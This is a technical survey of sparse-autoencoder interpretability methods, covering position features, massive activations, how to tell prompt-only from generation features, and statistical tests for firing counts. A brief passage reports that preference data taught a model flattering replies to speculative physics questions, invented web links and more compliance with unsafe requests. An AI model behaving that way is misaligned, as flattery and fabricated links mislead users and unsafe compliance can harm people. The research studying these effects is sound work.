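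It is therefore more informative to test how much position information a group of features carries together. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) does this for image models that divide an image into patches and add a learned vector for each patch's position. In one model, 20 SAE features cover the grid of patches, and the other models have 18 to 24 such features. A classifier identified a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time from the intact activations, 99.1% with a random group of features set to zero, and 22.9% with the 20 positional features set to zero. On another measure of spatial structure, zeroing random groups had little effect even when they matched the positional features in firing rate and activation size. The 22.9% accuracy without the 20 positional features suggests that other features also carry some position information.

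### The first token and massive activations

The first token of a text can have an extreme vector whatever the word is. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this to attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. This pushes the vector towards a direction that a later step in the layer greatly amplifies. The resulting extreme values in a few coordinates of the vector are called massive activations. They serve as attention sinks, which absorb surplus attention from later tokens.

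Periods and newlines can behave similarly, because in several attention heads they are almost as isolated as a first token. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." has massive activations mainly at "Summer" and the first period. Massive activations at periods therefore seem to depend on position as well as on the token itself.

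Massive activations strongly affect SAEs. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the first principal component (PC1) of the activations accounts for 70 to 99.9% of their variance in the middle layers of ten models. An SAE trained to minimise squared error has to reproduce this component accurately, but TopK allows many ways to do so. Suppose PC1 is the direction $(1, 0)$ and the SAE has to produce $(10, 0)$. One feature with that direction and an activation of 10 is enough. Two features with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ also work if each has an activation of 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. So does a pair with directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ and activations of 6.25.

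Different training runs produce different combinations. The study calls features that jointly rebuild PC1 "tiles", and each of its ten SAEs has between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of the live features. It counts a feature as shared if another run has a feature whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. Only 0 to 2.6% of tiles are shared, compared with 44 to 68% of all features. An L1 penalty should make runs agree more, because it favors low total activation, and the single aligned feature has the lowest (10, compared with 16.7 and 12.5 for the pairs). SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty did share 95 to 100% of their 50 most important features.

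In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features that fire on a token with massive activations are at least slightly aligned with PC1. The firings at such a token therefore serve almost entirely to reconstruct PC1 and carry little information about the text. A search for features that peak at the first position would find many of these features, but the same search in another SAE for the same model would find mostly different ones.

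In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the tiles are 62 features that fire almost exclusively at the BOS token, and only 3% of them are shared between runs. They would count as perfect position features if the BOS token were included, but as dead or nearly dead if it were excluded, as is common practice.

Excluding the first position also removes most of the underlying problem in some models, but not in others. The table gives PC1's share of the variance in texts of up to 128 tokens:

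| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama with its usual BOS token, massive activations occur mainly at the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they must also occur elsewhere, since excluding the first position barely changes the share. The same is true of Llama without a BOS token, perhaps because periods and newlines then act as sinks. For Gemma 2 2B, excluding special tokens as well as the first position lowers the share to 14.9%. This suggests that the BOS token was not always in the first position, so a program should find it by its token ID rather than by position.

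Another experiment in the same study separates position from content more directly. The researchers replaced each activation's PC1 component with either its overall average or its average at the same position, and measured the model's prediction loss. For Llama, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 with the overall average but stayed at 2.60 with the position average, so its predictions need only the part of this component that position determines. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and to 4.44 with the position average, so position determines only part of what its predictions need.

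Excluding tokens by vector length works better for models like Qwen. In the study's tests of the public Qwen-Scope SAEs, excluding every vector more than ten times as long as the median removed about 0.8% of tokens and, at the early and middle layers, reduced PC1's share of the variance from over 99% to about 3%.

A feature tied to the first token can also be hard to identify from its firing record. The third densest feature in Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs has large activations only at the first position, typically between 14.6 and 14.8. But it also fires weakly elsewhere, on about 30% of all tokens, which they conjecture is interference. Their contexts are 64 tokens long, so about 95% of this feature's firings occur after the first position, and a histogram of its positions would look almost flat. Weighting each firing by its activation, or counting only strong firings, would show the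 peak.

### Reconstruction error along the text

Position affects both which features fire and how well the SAE works, since reconstruction error tends to rise later in the text. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that relative reconstruction error was by far the lowest at the first position. Yet replacing the first token's vector with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than doing the same at other positions. They suggest that even a small relative error in this vector can do harm because later tokens attend to it.

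How the error rises with token position depends on which part of the model the SAE reads. In the SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues tested in 2024 on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error on the attention output is almost flat after 100 tokens, the error on the residual stream takes longer to level off, and the error on the MLP output peaks early. They speculate that MLP layers mostly process short phrases, which would explain the early peak, whereas attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on.

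A higher reconstruction error at late positions means the SAE captures less of the activation there. A feature may therefore fire less often late in a text even if the model represents the concept equally well throughout.

Comparisons between context lengths can also mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested a public SAE for Pythia-160M on contexts of 128 and 2,049 tokens. The unexplained share of the variance rose from 2.4% to 11.9%, but outside PC1 it fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%. The SAE only seemed to get worse with longer contexts because first tokens, which are easy to reconstruct and contribute a lot of variance, were a smaller share of the sample. This does not explain the curves of Gao et al. or Lieberum et al., who measured each position separately.

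### Tests that move the text

To show whether a feature depends on position or content, an experiment must vary the two independently. The simplest way is to insert neutral text before a passage. If this moves all the passage's tokens $n$ places later, a feature tied to content should also fire $n$ places later, while a feature tied to distance from the start should still fire at its original positions.

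Two scores describe the outcome. The content score is the share of the original firings that recur on the same tokens of the passage, and the position score is the share that recur at the same positions. Feature C in the example record fires on the first two tokens of every sequence. With a prefix of five tokens, four outcomes are possible:

| C now fires at | Content score | Position score | Likely reading |
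|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 0 | It responds to the words that open the passage |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | It responds to the start of the context |
| 1, 2, 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | It responds to the opening of any text, including the prefix |
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | It needs these words at the start of the context |

The prefix has to be longer than the feature's runs. For example, feature A fires at positions 3 to 10 of one sequence. If its firing depends on content, a five-token prefix moves the run to positions 8 to 15. The feature still fires at three of its eight original positions, which gives a misleading position score of 3/8. Dense features also reach high scores by chance, so the scores should be compared with scores for randomly shifted firings.

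Gao and colleagues include a minimal version of this test in their automatic explanations. They insert one padding token at the start of a text to check whether the explanation should depend on absolute position. Shifting the text by one token can reveal a feature tied to the first position, but would barely affect a feature tied to a range of twenty positions.

A longer prefix should leave the BOS token in first place, since otherwise the test also changes which token has the massive activation. It should also keep the passage within the length of the SAE's training texts, or the SAE may produce spurious firings. The prefix also gives the model more context, which could by itself activate a feature that needs context. Comparing a related prefix with an unrelated one of the same length helps separate this effect from that of position. A feature that tracks position should respond equally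 to both, while one that draws on earlier content should respond more to the related one.

Moving a passage within its document changes its position without adding new words. If several passages each appear at several places, the average firing rate for each place shows the effect of position, and the average for each passage shows the effect of content. The ideal case of this design is the complete list of GPT-2's input vectors, where each passage is a single token. In deeper layers, the result also depends on what comes before the passage, so each combination of passage and place needs to be tested with several different preceding texts.

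To test features that measure distance from a boundary, one should change the boundary marks, for example by adding newlines inside a paragraph, removing those between paragraphs, or wrapping the same text at a new width. It is best to try several kinds of mark, because the model may use more than the obvious one. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters "@@", which mark sections in lists of code changes, into a line of ordinary prose. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous newline then also attended to "@@", and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. A feature that seems to measure distance from the last newline might therefore also reset at other marks. To check that the effect was specific, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Most pairs changed the probability of a newline only moderately, and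 the few that disrupted it strongly were mostly related to code or delimiters.

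## How to tell a prompt-only feature from a generation feature

A prompt comes before its reply, so a feature tied to early positions will fire mostly in prompts even if it has nothing to do with who wrote the text. Feature C in the example record could be such a feature, because it fires on the first two tokens of every sequence, which always belong to the prompt. The first step in telling whether a feature depends on position or authorship is to set a rule for where the prompt ends.

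### Where the prompt ends

Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that every chat model continues a single sequence of tokens, which contains both the user's messages and the model's replies. A chat template joins the messages into that sequence and adds tokens that mark who is speaking. In Gemma's template, five tokens separate the user's last word from the reply: an end-of-turn marker, a newline, a start-of-turn marker, the word "model" and another newline.

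Tokens the program supplies count as the prompt, and tokens the model samples count as generated text. The header of the reply belongs to the prompt because, as Hugging Face shows, the program normally adds it to the input before the model generates anything. The end-of-turn marker that closes the reply belongs to the generated text because the model samples it.

Counting template tokens separately is still better. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They call a feature chat-only if its decoder vector for the base model has almost zero length, and 40% of these features fire mainly on template tokens. Many of those would count as prompt-only if the template were treated as part of the prompt, although they may respond to the structure of the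 conversation rather than to the user's words.

A language model uses its activations at each token to predict the next one, so its activations at the last prompt token produce the first token of the reply. A feature that fires only there would count as prompt-only, even though it may help determine how the reply begins. For Gemma, the last prompt token is the final newline. *Many Are My Names* cites earlier evidence that the activations just before a reply predict the emotion the reply expresses.

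Moving the measured position by a few tokens can change the result a lot. Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a model's activations in *When Benchmarks Lie*. On one dataset, accuracy was 65% at the final template token and 43% at the last token of the user's message. On another, the accuracies at these positions were 29% and 71%. Firings on the last prompt token should therefore have their own counter. Someone who wants to know which features produce the reply can move the boundary back by one token, so that the last prompt token counts as generation.

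### Sampled and recorded replies

Many conversation datasets contain replies that people or other models wrote. Running the model on these transcripts shows how often features fire on text in the assistant's turn, but the model might never have written that text itself. The firing rates describe the model's own output only if the replies were sampled from it.

A generation feature must respond to something in the sequence, such as the role markers, the position, or the kind of text the model tends to write. No feature can detect sampling, because the model computes the same activations when it reads a recorded reply as when it samples the same tokens.

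A claim about what features do during generation needs sampled text, but recorded text makes it possible to compare two models on exactly the same tokens. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used both in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, a study of a training method in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. They measured firing rates on held-out text that was the same for all models, and changes in the student's predictions on answers the student had sampled.

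### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Calling a feature "prompt-only" could mean any of the following:

- In one conversation, it fires in the prompt but not in the reply.
- In a whole sample of conversations, it fires on prompt tokens but on no generated token.
- It fires at a lower rate on generated tokens than on prompt tokens.

A feature may fire only in the prompt of a given conversation because the reply is short. The replies in *Many Are My Names* are 50 tokens long, and a feature that fires independently on 0.1% of tokens would not fire at all in 95% of them. The term "prompt-only feature" is best kept for features that fire in prompts but never in replies across a whole sample, with the sample size stated, because by the rule of three such a feature could still have a low firing rate in replies.

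A feature that fires 10,000 times in prompts and three times in replies is not prompt-only, but its rate is clearly lower in replies if the prompts and replies are of similar total length. Feature D is prompt-only in the example record, but it fired only once, which is hardly any evidence about its rates. For most purposes, a difference in rates is a more useful claim than "prompt-only", because one stray activation just above the threshold cannot overturn it.

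### Comparing the two rates

Suppose a feature fires $c_p$ times on $N_p$ prompt tokens and $c_g$ times on $N_g$ generated tokens. The ratio of the two rates is undefined if $c_p$ is zero, and its logarithm is undefined if either count is. Yu and colleagues had the same problem when they compared a feature's firing counts before and after training, $c$ and $c'$. They added one to each:

$$\log_2\frac{c'+1}{c+1}$$

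They counted both on the same tokens, so the formula needs no token totals. Prompts and replies usually differ in length, and then adding one to each count before dividing by the token totals introduces a bias. If there are nine times as many prompt tokens as generated ones, a feature that never fires gets a ratio of $(1/N_g)/(1/N_p) = 9$ and looks like a strong generation feature. The remedy is to split the added count in proportion to the tokens. With $q = N_p/(N_p+N_g)$ for the prompt's share of all tokens, the log ratio becomes

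$$\ell = \log_2\frac{\big(c_g+2(1-q)\big)/N_g}{\big(c_p+2q\big)/N_p}$$

A feature that never fires now scores zero. If the prompt and the generation have the same number of tokens, the formula again adds one to each count. The example record has 24 prompt tokens and 16 generated ones, so $q$ is 0.6.

| Feature | Firings in prompts | Firings in generated text | Log ratio $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
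| A | 4 | 4 | 0.47 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.47 |
| C | 8 | 0 | −2.94 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −0.87 |

A and B have higher rates on generated tokens, but this alone does not make them generation features. If a feature is equally likely to fire on a prompt token and a generated token, each of its $n$ firings falls on a generated token with probability $1-q$. The expected number on generated tokens is then $n(1-q)$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{nq(1-q)}$. For A and B, the expected number is 3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so four firings is within one standard deviation. For a feature with 100 firings, the expected number is 40 with a standard deviation of 4.9, so 55 would be three standard deviations above it.

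With enough data, even a trivial difference passes this test. For a feature with a million firings, a ratio of 1.004 is two standard deviations above 1. The definition of a generation feature should therefore include a minimum ratio. Yu and colleagues treat changes of up to 20% as small, which seems a sensible limit here too.

A ratio based on few firings is also imprecise. If the firings are independent, the natural logarithm of the unadjusted ratio has a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/c_p+1/c_g}$. With 50 firings on each side, the 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by about 1.5 to the ratio multiplied by about 1.5. With 500 on each side, the factor is 1.13. Yu and colleagues required at least 100 firings across the two versions of the student combined for their overall comparison, and 1,000 for ranking the features that changed most.

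### How many firings a prompt-only claim needs

If a feature's firings are independent and ignore the boundary, each falls in the prompt with probability $q$. All $n$ firings then fall there with probability $q^n$. To bring this below 5%, the feature needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln q}$$

firings. When prompts make up 60% of the tokens, five firings give 7.8% and six give 4.7%, so the minimum is six. At 90% the minimum is 29. If the prompt's share varies between conversations, the probability is the product of the shares $q_s$ of the conversations in which the firings occurred, with one factor per firing.

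An SAE has thousands of features, and each one is a separate test. If none of 65,536 features had any tie to the prompt, tests at the 5% level could still yield about 3,300 false findings. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. It keeps the probability of even one false finding below 5% but requires many more firings:

| Prompt share of tokens | Firings needed for one feature | Firings needed when testing 65,536 |
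|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 134 |

For an exploratory search, this is stricter than necessary. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among the features that pass. The program sorts the $M$ probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last position $k$ at which the probability is at most $0.05\,k/M$, and passes the first $k$ features. If 2,000 of the 65,536 features pass, the cut-off is 0.0015, and at a prompt share of 0.6 a prompt-only feature needs 13 firings to pass instead of 28.

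Leaving out features with too few firings to pass the test also helps, since this reduces $M$. The choice must depend only on a feature's total number of firings, because selecting features whose firings are in the prompt would invalidate the test.

Yu and colleagues looked for features that training had created or removed. They counted a feature as gained or lost if it fired at least ten times in one version of the student and never in the other. On 3,019,499 tokens, none of the 32,768 features met this rule in any of their three main experiments, and over 98% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%.

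The same rule can compare prompts with replies, but the minimum count should then depend on the prompt share and on the direction of the claim. A feature would fire on exactly the same tokens in two identical models, so the choice of text could not produce a count of ten against zero. Prompts and replies consist of different tokens, so such a count can arise by chance. If prompts make up 60% of the tokens, ten independent firings all fall in the prompt with probability 0.6%, which would give about 400 false findings if 65,536 features each fired ten times. If prompts make up 90%, the probability is 35%, while the probability that all ten fall in the generated text is one in ten billion.

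### What the example record supports

Feature D fired only once, and that firing had a 0.6 probability of falling in the prompt by chance. Calling the feature prompt-only describes where it fired, but is no evidence that the feature is tied to the prompt.

Feature C fires eight times, always in prompts. If each firing independently had a 0.6 chance of landing in a prompt, the probability of this would be $0.6^8$, or about 0.017. If instead the two firings in each sequence can move freely within it, both land on the six prompt tokens with probability $15/45 = 1/3$, and this happens in all four sequences with probability $(1/3)^4$, or about 0.012. But C's firings form runs of two tokens, and the evidence is weaker under the null model that moves whole runs. A run of two can start at nine positions, five of which keep it inside the prompt, so the probability for all four sequences is $(5/9)^4$,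 or about 0.095.

Under the same null model, the probability that all four runs start at the same position is 0.0014. The evidence that C fires at a fixed position is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it fires only in the prompt. For a large sample, $q^n$ gives a quick approximation if $n$ is the number of runs instead of the number of firings. For C this gives $0.6^4$, or 0.13. If several runs tend to occur in the same conversation, the number of conversations in which the feature fires is a safer value for $n$.

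### What else differs between prompts and replies

Even a result that passes these tests shows only that firings differ between two sets of tokens. Prompts and replies differ in many ways, and each needs its own control:

| Difference | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Features for early positions look tied to the prompt | Compare both sides at matched positions |
| Length | Short replies give a feature few chances to fire | Compare rates, with equal numbers of tokens from each side |
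| Topic and source | One dataset's prompts contain an unusual kind of text | Leave out one dataset at a time |
| Template | Features respond to fixed wording or markers | Rephrase the wording and count markers separately |
| Sampling temperature | The setting changes which words appear in replies | Draw several samples per prompt at more than one temperature |
| Role and style | Features respond to how assistants write | Place the same text in the other role |
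| SAE training text | The SAE works better on one side | Check the SAE on each side and repeat with another |

Prompt and reply tokens can be compared at the same positions only if prompts vary in length. Suppose half the conversations have prompts of 50 tokens, half have prompts of 150, and all end at position 200. A feature fires on 10% of the first 100 tokens, regardless of who wrote them, and never after that. Its overall rate is 7.5% in prompts and 2.5% in replies. Positions 51 to 100 fall in the reply in half the conversations and in the prompt in the other half, and the feature's rate at those positions is 10% in both.

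This control doesn't work for feature C, because a reply to an ordinary prompt never starts at position 1. If the model generated text from the BOS token alone, the generated tokens would start at position 1. If C still fired on the first two tokens, it would not be a prompt-only feature.

Topic is harder to match, because prompts often contain pasted emails or code while replies explain that material. A difference in vocabulary alone may change firing rates, since many features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* depend heavily on a few tokens. The source of a text can also distort a comparison. Fomin found that a classifier could use SAE features to identify which of 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts a prompt came from, with 96.6% accuracy.

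To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin retrained the classifier for malicious prompts with each dataset left out in turn. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 kept no more than half their weight when at least one of the datasets was left out. Six of these 14 fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so the ratio of firing rates would not have revealed their dependence on a dataset. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 of the original weight raises the share of the 50 features at or below it from 14% to 56%. The same check works for prompts and replies, by computing $\ell$ with each dataset left out and seeing whether the difference remains.

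Rephrasing a prompt helps control for its fixed wording. *Many Are My Names* rephrased the instructions that assign a role or request a story, for example by changing "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as". It kept only the features that were still active in at least 40% of samples after each change. A further test had the model continue the opening of a story. About 60% of the features found only in the story setting passed with a new instruction but failed this test, so they may be tied to starting a story rather than to telling one.

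When each prompt has several sampled replies, the program should count the prompt only once. If it stores eight replies to one prompt as eight full transcripts, a single firing in the prompt is counted eight times. At a prompt share of 0.6, the test then gives 0.017 for that one firing. Sampling temperature also affects which features fire in the replies, because a higher temperature makes less probable words, and the features that respond to them, more common.

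### Placing the same text in the other role

Users and assistants write differently, so comparing ordinary messages cannot show whether a feature responds to the assistant's role or to an assistant's writing style. To control for style, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped each passage of web text in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, the reply and tool output. They then trained classifiers to predict the role from the activations. Because the text was the same in every role, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers.

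The classifier for gpt-oss-20b gave the reasoning tokens in a correctly marked conversation about gardening an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all markers removed and 85% when the markers assigned the whole conversation to the user. The way the text was written therefore affected the classifier more than the markers did. This is one conversation, but Ye and colleagues report similar results for other roles and models. It suggests that many apparent generation features could be features for the style of replies.

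*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reuses this design with 700 documents, 70 of them held out for validation, and reads activations only on the content, not on the markers. For SAE features, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Collect user messages and sampled replies.
2. Place each passage once in the user's turn and once in the assistant's turn, with preceding text of equal length so that it starts at the same position.
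3. Record the firings on the passage itself and ignore the template tokens.
4. For each feature, count the tokens on which it fires in only one of the two versions.

Both versions contain the same tokens, so the formula and count rule of Yu and colleagues need no adjustment for length. If the role makes no difference, a firing that occurs in only one version is equally likely to be in either. The probability that ten independent firings of this kind all occur in the user version is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001. When firings cluster, it is better to compare the versions passage by passage, recording which one has more firings.

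A feature that fires equally in both versions responds to the content or style of the passage, while one that fires mainly in the assistant version responds to the role. However, a polished answer is unusual in a user's turn, so some features may respond to the mismatch between text and role. Using web text that fits neither role particularly well, as Ye and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

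### SAEs trained on other text

Public SAEs are often trained on a base model and ordinary web text, while prompts and replies come from its chat version. Whether this matters depends on the model. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, SAEs trained on the base model transferred well to the chat model. Replacing the chat model's middle-layer activations with the base SAE's reconstruction gave nearly the same prediction loss as using an SAE trained on the chat model. Transfer failed for the first Gemma 2B model, probably because chat training had changed its weights more than usual.

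SAEs with similar loss can have different firing statistics. On Mistral's chat model, the base SAE had a higher L0, so its features fired more often on average. Each SAE also failed on some very long activation vectors from the other model. These made up less than 1% of tokens, and the comparison excluded them. In Mistral's chat model, 53% of these tokens were BOS tokens and 46% were newlines. If replies contain more newlines than prompts, an SAE that fails on such tokens could create a difference in firing statistics between prompts and replies.

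Neither SAE was trained on text in chat format. On about 50 instructions with replies sampled from Mistral's chat model, both reconstructed activations less well than on the web text they were trained on, but the base SAE did about as well as the chat SAE. The change of text may therefore matter more than the change from base to chat model, although 50 instructions are a small sample. An SAE that reconstructs activations less well in either the prompt or the reply may also miss more firings there.

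The program should therefore report reconstruction error and L0 separately for prompts and replies. If L0 is 50 in prompts and 60 in replies, divide each feature's ratio by 1.2 to correct for the difference, as with position. Under a strict TopK rule, L0 is fixed, so a problem can show up only in the reconstruction error.

The most direct control is to repeat the comparison with an SAE trained on conversations. This could be an existing SAE that has been fine-tuned, rather than one trained from scratch. Fine-tuning the SAE for Mistral's base model on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations gave results comparable to an SAE trained on 800 million tokens. Those 5 million tokens were also web text, so we don't yet know whether so little training is enough for text in chat format.

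## What features do on the two sides of the prompt boundary

The data needed to count prompt-only features already exist for at least one model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) recorded features separately in the prompts and replies of nearly 260,000 examples, but they used the records to study what a model will learn from a given set of training data.

### Prompts, chosen replies and rejected replies

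The examples come from Dolci, a public dataset in which each prompt has two replies, one labelled as preferred ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make chosen replies more probable relative to rejected ones. Bhalla and colleagues ran the texts through a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not yet been trained with DPO, using a BatchTopK SAE with about 65,000 features and a $k$ of 128. For each feature, they stored the maximum activation and the share of tokens on which it fired, separately for the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply.

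Comparing two lists from the analysis comes close to identifying the features that fire only in prompts in this sample. The first list contains the features that fire in at least 200 prompts. The second contains those that fire in the replies of at least 200 examples and meet two conditions on how much they vary. Features on only the first list are candidates, but they would include a feature that fires in the replies of 199 examples. The replies also come from a dataset, so a count of prompt-only features would not describe the model's own output.

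The comparison that Bhalla and colleagues made starts from the difference between the chosen and the rejected reply. They grouped features that fire on similar prompts into prompt clusters, and features whose differences vary together into reply clusters. For prompt cluster $k$ and reply cluster $m$, they computed

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in S(k)} u_{i,m} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin S(k)} u_{i,m}$$

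Here $u_{i,m}$ is the average standardized difference between the two replies of example $i$ over the features in cluster $m$, and $S(k)$ contains the examples whose prompts express cluster $k$ most strongly. A positive value means that the preference for replies with cluster $m$'s features is stronger in $S(k)$ than in the other examples. This can show whether a dataset rewards refusing dangerous requests or refusing harmless ones. Comparing all chosen replies with all rejected replies would show only which group contains more refusals.

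A second analysis groups the examples by the topic of their replies and identifies which features appear more often in the preferred replies. It counts a feature as present if it fires on more than 1% of a reply's tokens, so that one firing in a long reply doesn't count. But under this rule, rare features pass more easily in short replies. A feature that fires independently on 0.5% of tokens passes in 22% of 50-token replies, where one firing is enough, but in only 4% of 500-token replies, where it needs six. The mean firing rate is about 0.2%, so at least four-fifths of the features fire on less than 1% of tokens overall. Bhalla and colleagues compare each topic with the rest of the dataset, which removes a length effect common to all topics but not one specific to a single topic.

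To test the predictions, they trained the model with DPO and sampled replies to Dolci prompts before and after. The predicted changes in feature clusters matched the actual ones with an $R^2$ of 0.9 in the analysis by reply topic and 0.58 in the analysis by prompt. The second figure may be lower because many prompt clusters are rare, some making up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures come from prompts in the training dataset, so the match could be weaker on other prompts.

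The analysis by reply topic found examples that reward complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard tests. The analysis by prompt found narrower patterns, such as flattering replies to speculative physics questions and invented web links in replies about sensitive subjects. Bhalla and colleagues then tried to keep the model from learning four of these patterns. All four became weaker on average, but the change was statistically significant only for the invented links. An association between prompt features and reply features therefore helps predict what training will do but is not enough to isolate the cause.

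### Features at the turn boundary

*Many Are My Names* looks for features that depend on who is speaking. It compares Gemma 3 4B replying as itself, replying as one of four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing a story. The study covers 42,500 samples and three of the model's 34 layers. It reads features on the five template tokens between the user's message and the reply, on the word "you" in the message, and on the word "I" in the reply.

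Its cut-offs of 40% of samples for template tokens and 60% for the pronouns rest on rough assumptions. The 40% cut-off comes from assuming that an SAE splits one underlying feature into 2.5 parts on average, a figure based on other SAEs, so each part may fire in only $1/2.5$ of the samples. The 60% cut-off corrects for repeated words by assuming that a pronoun occurs twice per sample. Samples that contain "I" contain it 2.35 times on average, so the same formula would give a cut-off of about 70%.

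These and other filters reduced the features from 11,755 to 108 at layer 9, from 31,357 to 225 at layer 17, and from 26,364 to 196 at layer 22. One filter removes features that are about equally common in every setting, so the remaining features can't show how much all speakers have in common. The last newline before the reply accounts for 18 of the remaining features at layer 9, 83 at layer 17, and 90 at layer 22. This last prompt token therefore seems to carry more information about the coming speaker in the deeper layers.

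A few of the surviving features make the model behave more like an assistant when strengthened, such as by offering help or comforting the user. Features for such traits fire in 82% of samples on average when the model replies as itself and in 57% when it plays a persona, but in at most 2.2% of stories. A feature for validating the user's emotions fires in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every persona. The study concludes that a persona keeps a core of the assistant's traits and adds to it, while story characters lack that core.

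Another possible explanation is that some of these features respond to the situation rather than the speaker. In both the assistant and persona settings, the model answers an emotional user, often one who sends the identical message, but a request for a story contains nobody to comfort. Stories in which a character answers the same messages would help separate the two explanations.

Two features at layer 9 show how different the firing patterns behind similar prevalences can be. Both make the text more literary when strengthened and more like an assistant's when suppressed. The table gives the share of samples in which each fires at least once:

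| Setting | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Janitor | 100% | 100% |
| English teacher | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| Robot | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Dog | 96.7% | 100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Story continued from a given opening | 20.5% | 100% |

Feature 4360 fires on only 1 to 3% of tokens, mainly at the last newline before the reply. Feature 133 fires on 21 to 43% of tokens, in long runs over a character's speech. In the last row, where the model continued a story without having been asked for one, feature 133 still fired in every sample, but feature 4360 seldom did. Feature 4360 therefore seems to respond to the request for a story or a role, and feature 133 to the performance of it.

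Feature 133 also fires in 23% of the assistant samples in which the user expresses stress, and in 16% of those in which the user expresses anger. Some of these replies are oddly theatrical and include stage directions. The percentages cover the prompt and the reply together, so they don't show whether the feature fired first on the user's dramatic wording or on the model's own.

The reliability of measurements at template tokens depends on how well the SAE handles those tokens. SAE training usually joins documents and cuts them into blocks of equal length, so a token can attend to unrelated text that precedes it. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) processed each conversation separately in the model's chat template. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, 21.1% of the resulting features were of high quality by their measure, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two SAEs trained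 on blocks. One of those two was trained on the same conversations, so the choice of text cannot explain the whole difference.

Li and colleagues also report that changing the features active on special tokens, such as those that mark turns, can improve the text the model writes. This suggests that at least some of these features affect the reply as well as marking its format.

### Features over the course of a reply

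Some features matter mostly at the start of a reply. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. They gave each model 1,000 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, once asking for reasoning and once asking for just the answer. They selected the features whose activation at the first generation step differed most between the two prompts, and tested which of these changed the model's behaviour.

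In Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the selected feature peaks early in the reply and quickly decays. A plot of the firing rate by distance from the boundary would show this pattern, which an average over the whole reply would hide.

He and colleagues also strengthened the feature in the 8B model only at the first generation step, after a prompt that asked for just the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached with a chain-of-thought prompt, and the average reply grew from 17 tokens to 83. The same intervention had much less effect at later steps and soon had almost none. The effect of strengthening ten features together faded more gradually, so continuing to reason probably depends on more features than starting does.

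Whether the first generation step belongs to the prompt or the reply depends on how the boundary is defined. In one example, the model's most probable first words were numbers and a dollar sign, and an intervention made "Let" the most probable instead. This intervention took place on the prompt side, because the activations at the last prompt token produce the first word of the reply.

A model may treat part of its own output as prompt. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes experiments with SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before its answer. More than 95% of these chains in English begin with "Okay,", often followed by a restatement of the question. Strengthening features did not work from the first token of the chain and became effective only after the model had finished this opening phrase.

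Goodfire also found tokens with unusually strong activations near the end of the phrase, though such tokens normally occur at the very start of a reply. It hypothesizes that the phrase was so common in training that R1 in effect treats it as part of the prompt. Goodfire calls these early observations and has not tested them systematically. It also reports, without giving numbers, that the active features change strongly between the prompt (including the phrase), the chain of thought and the final answer.

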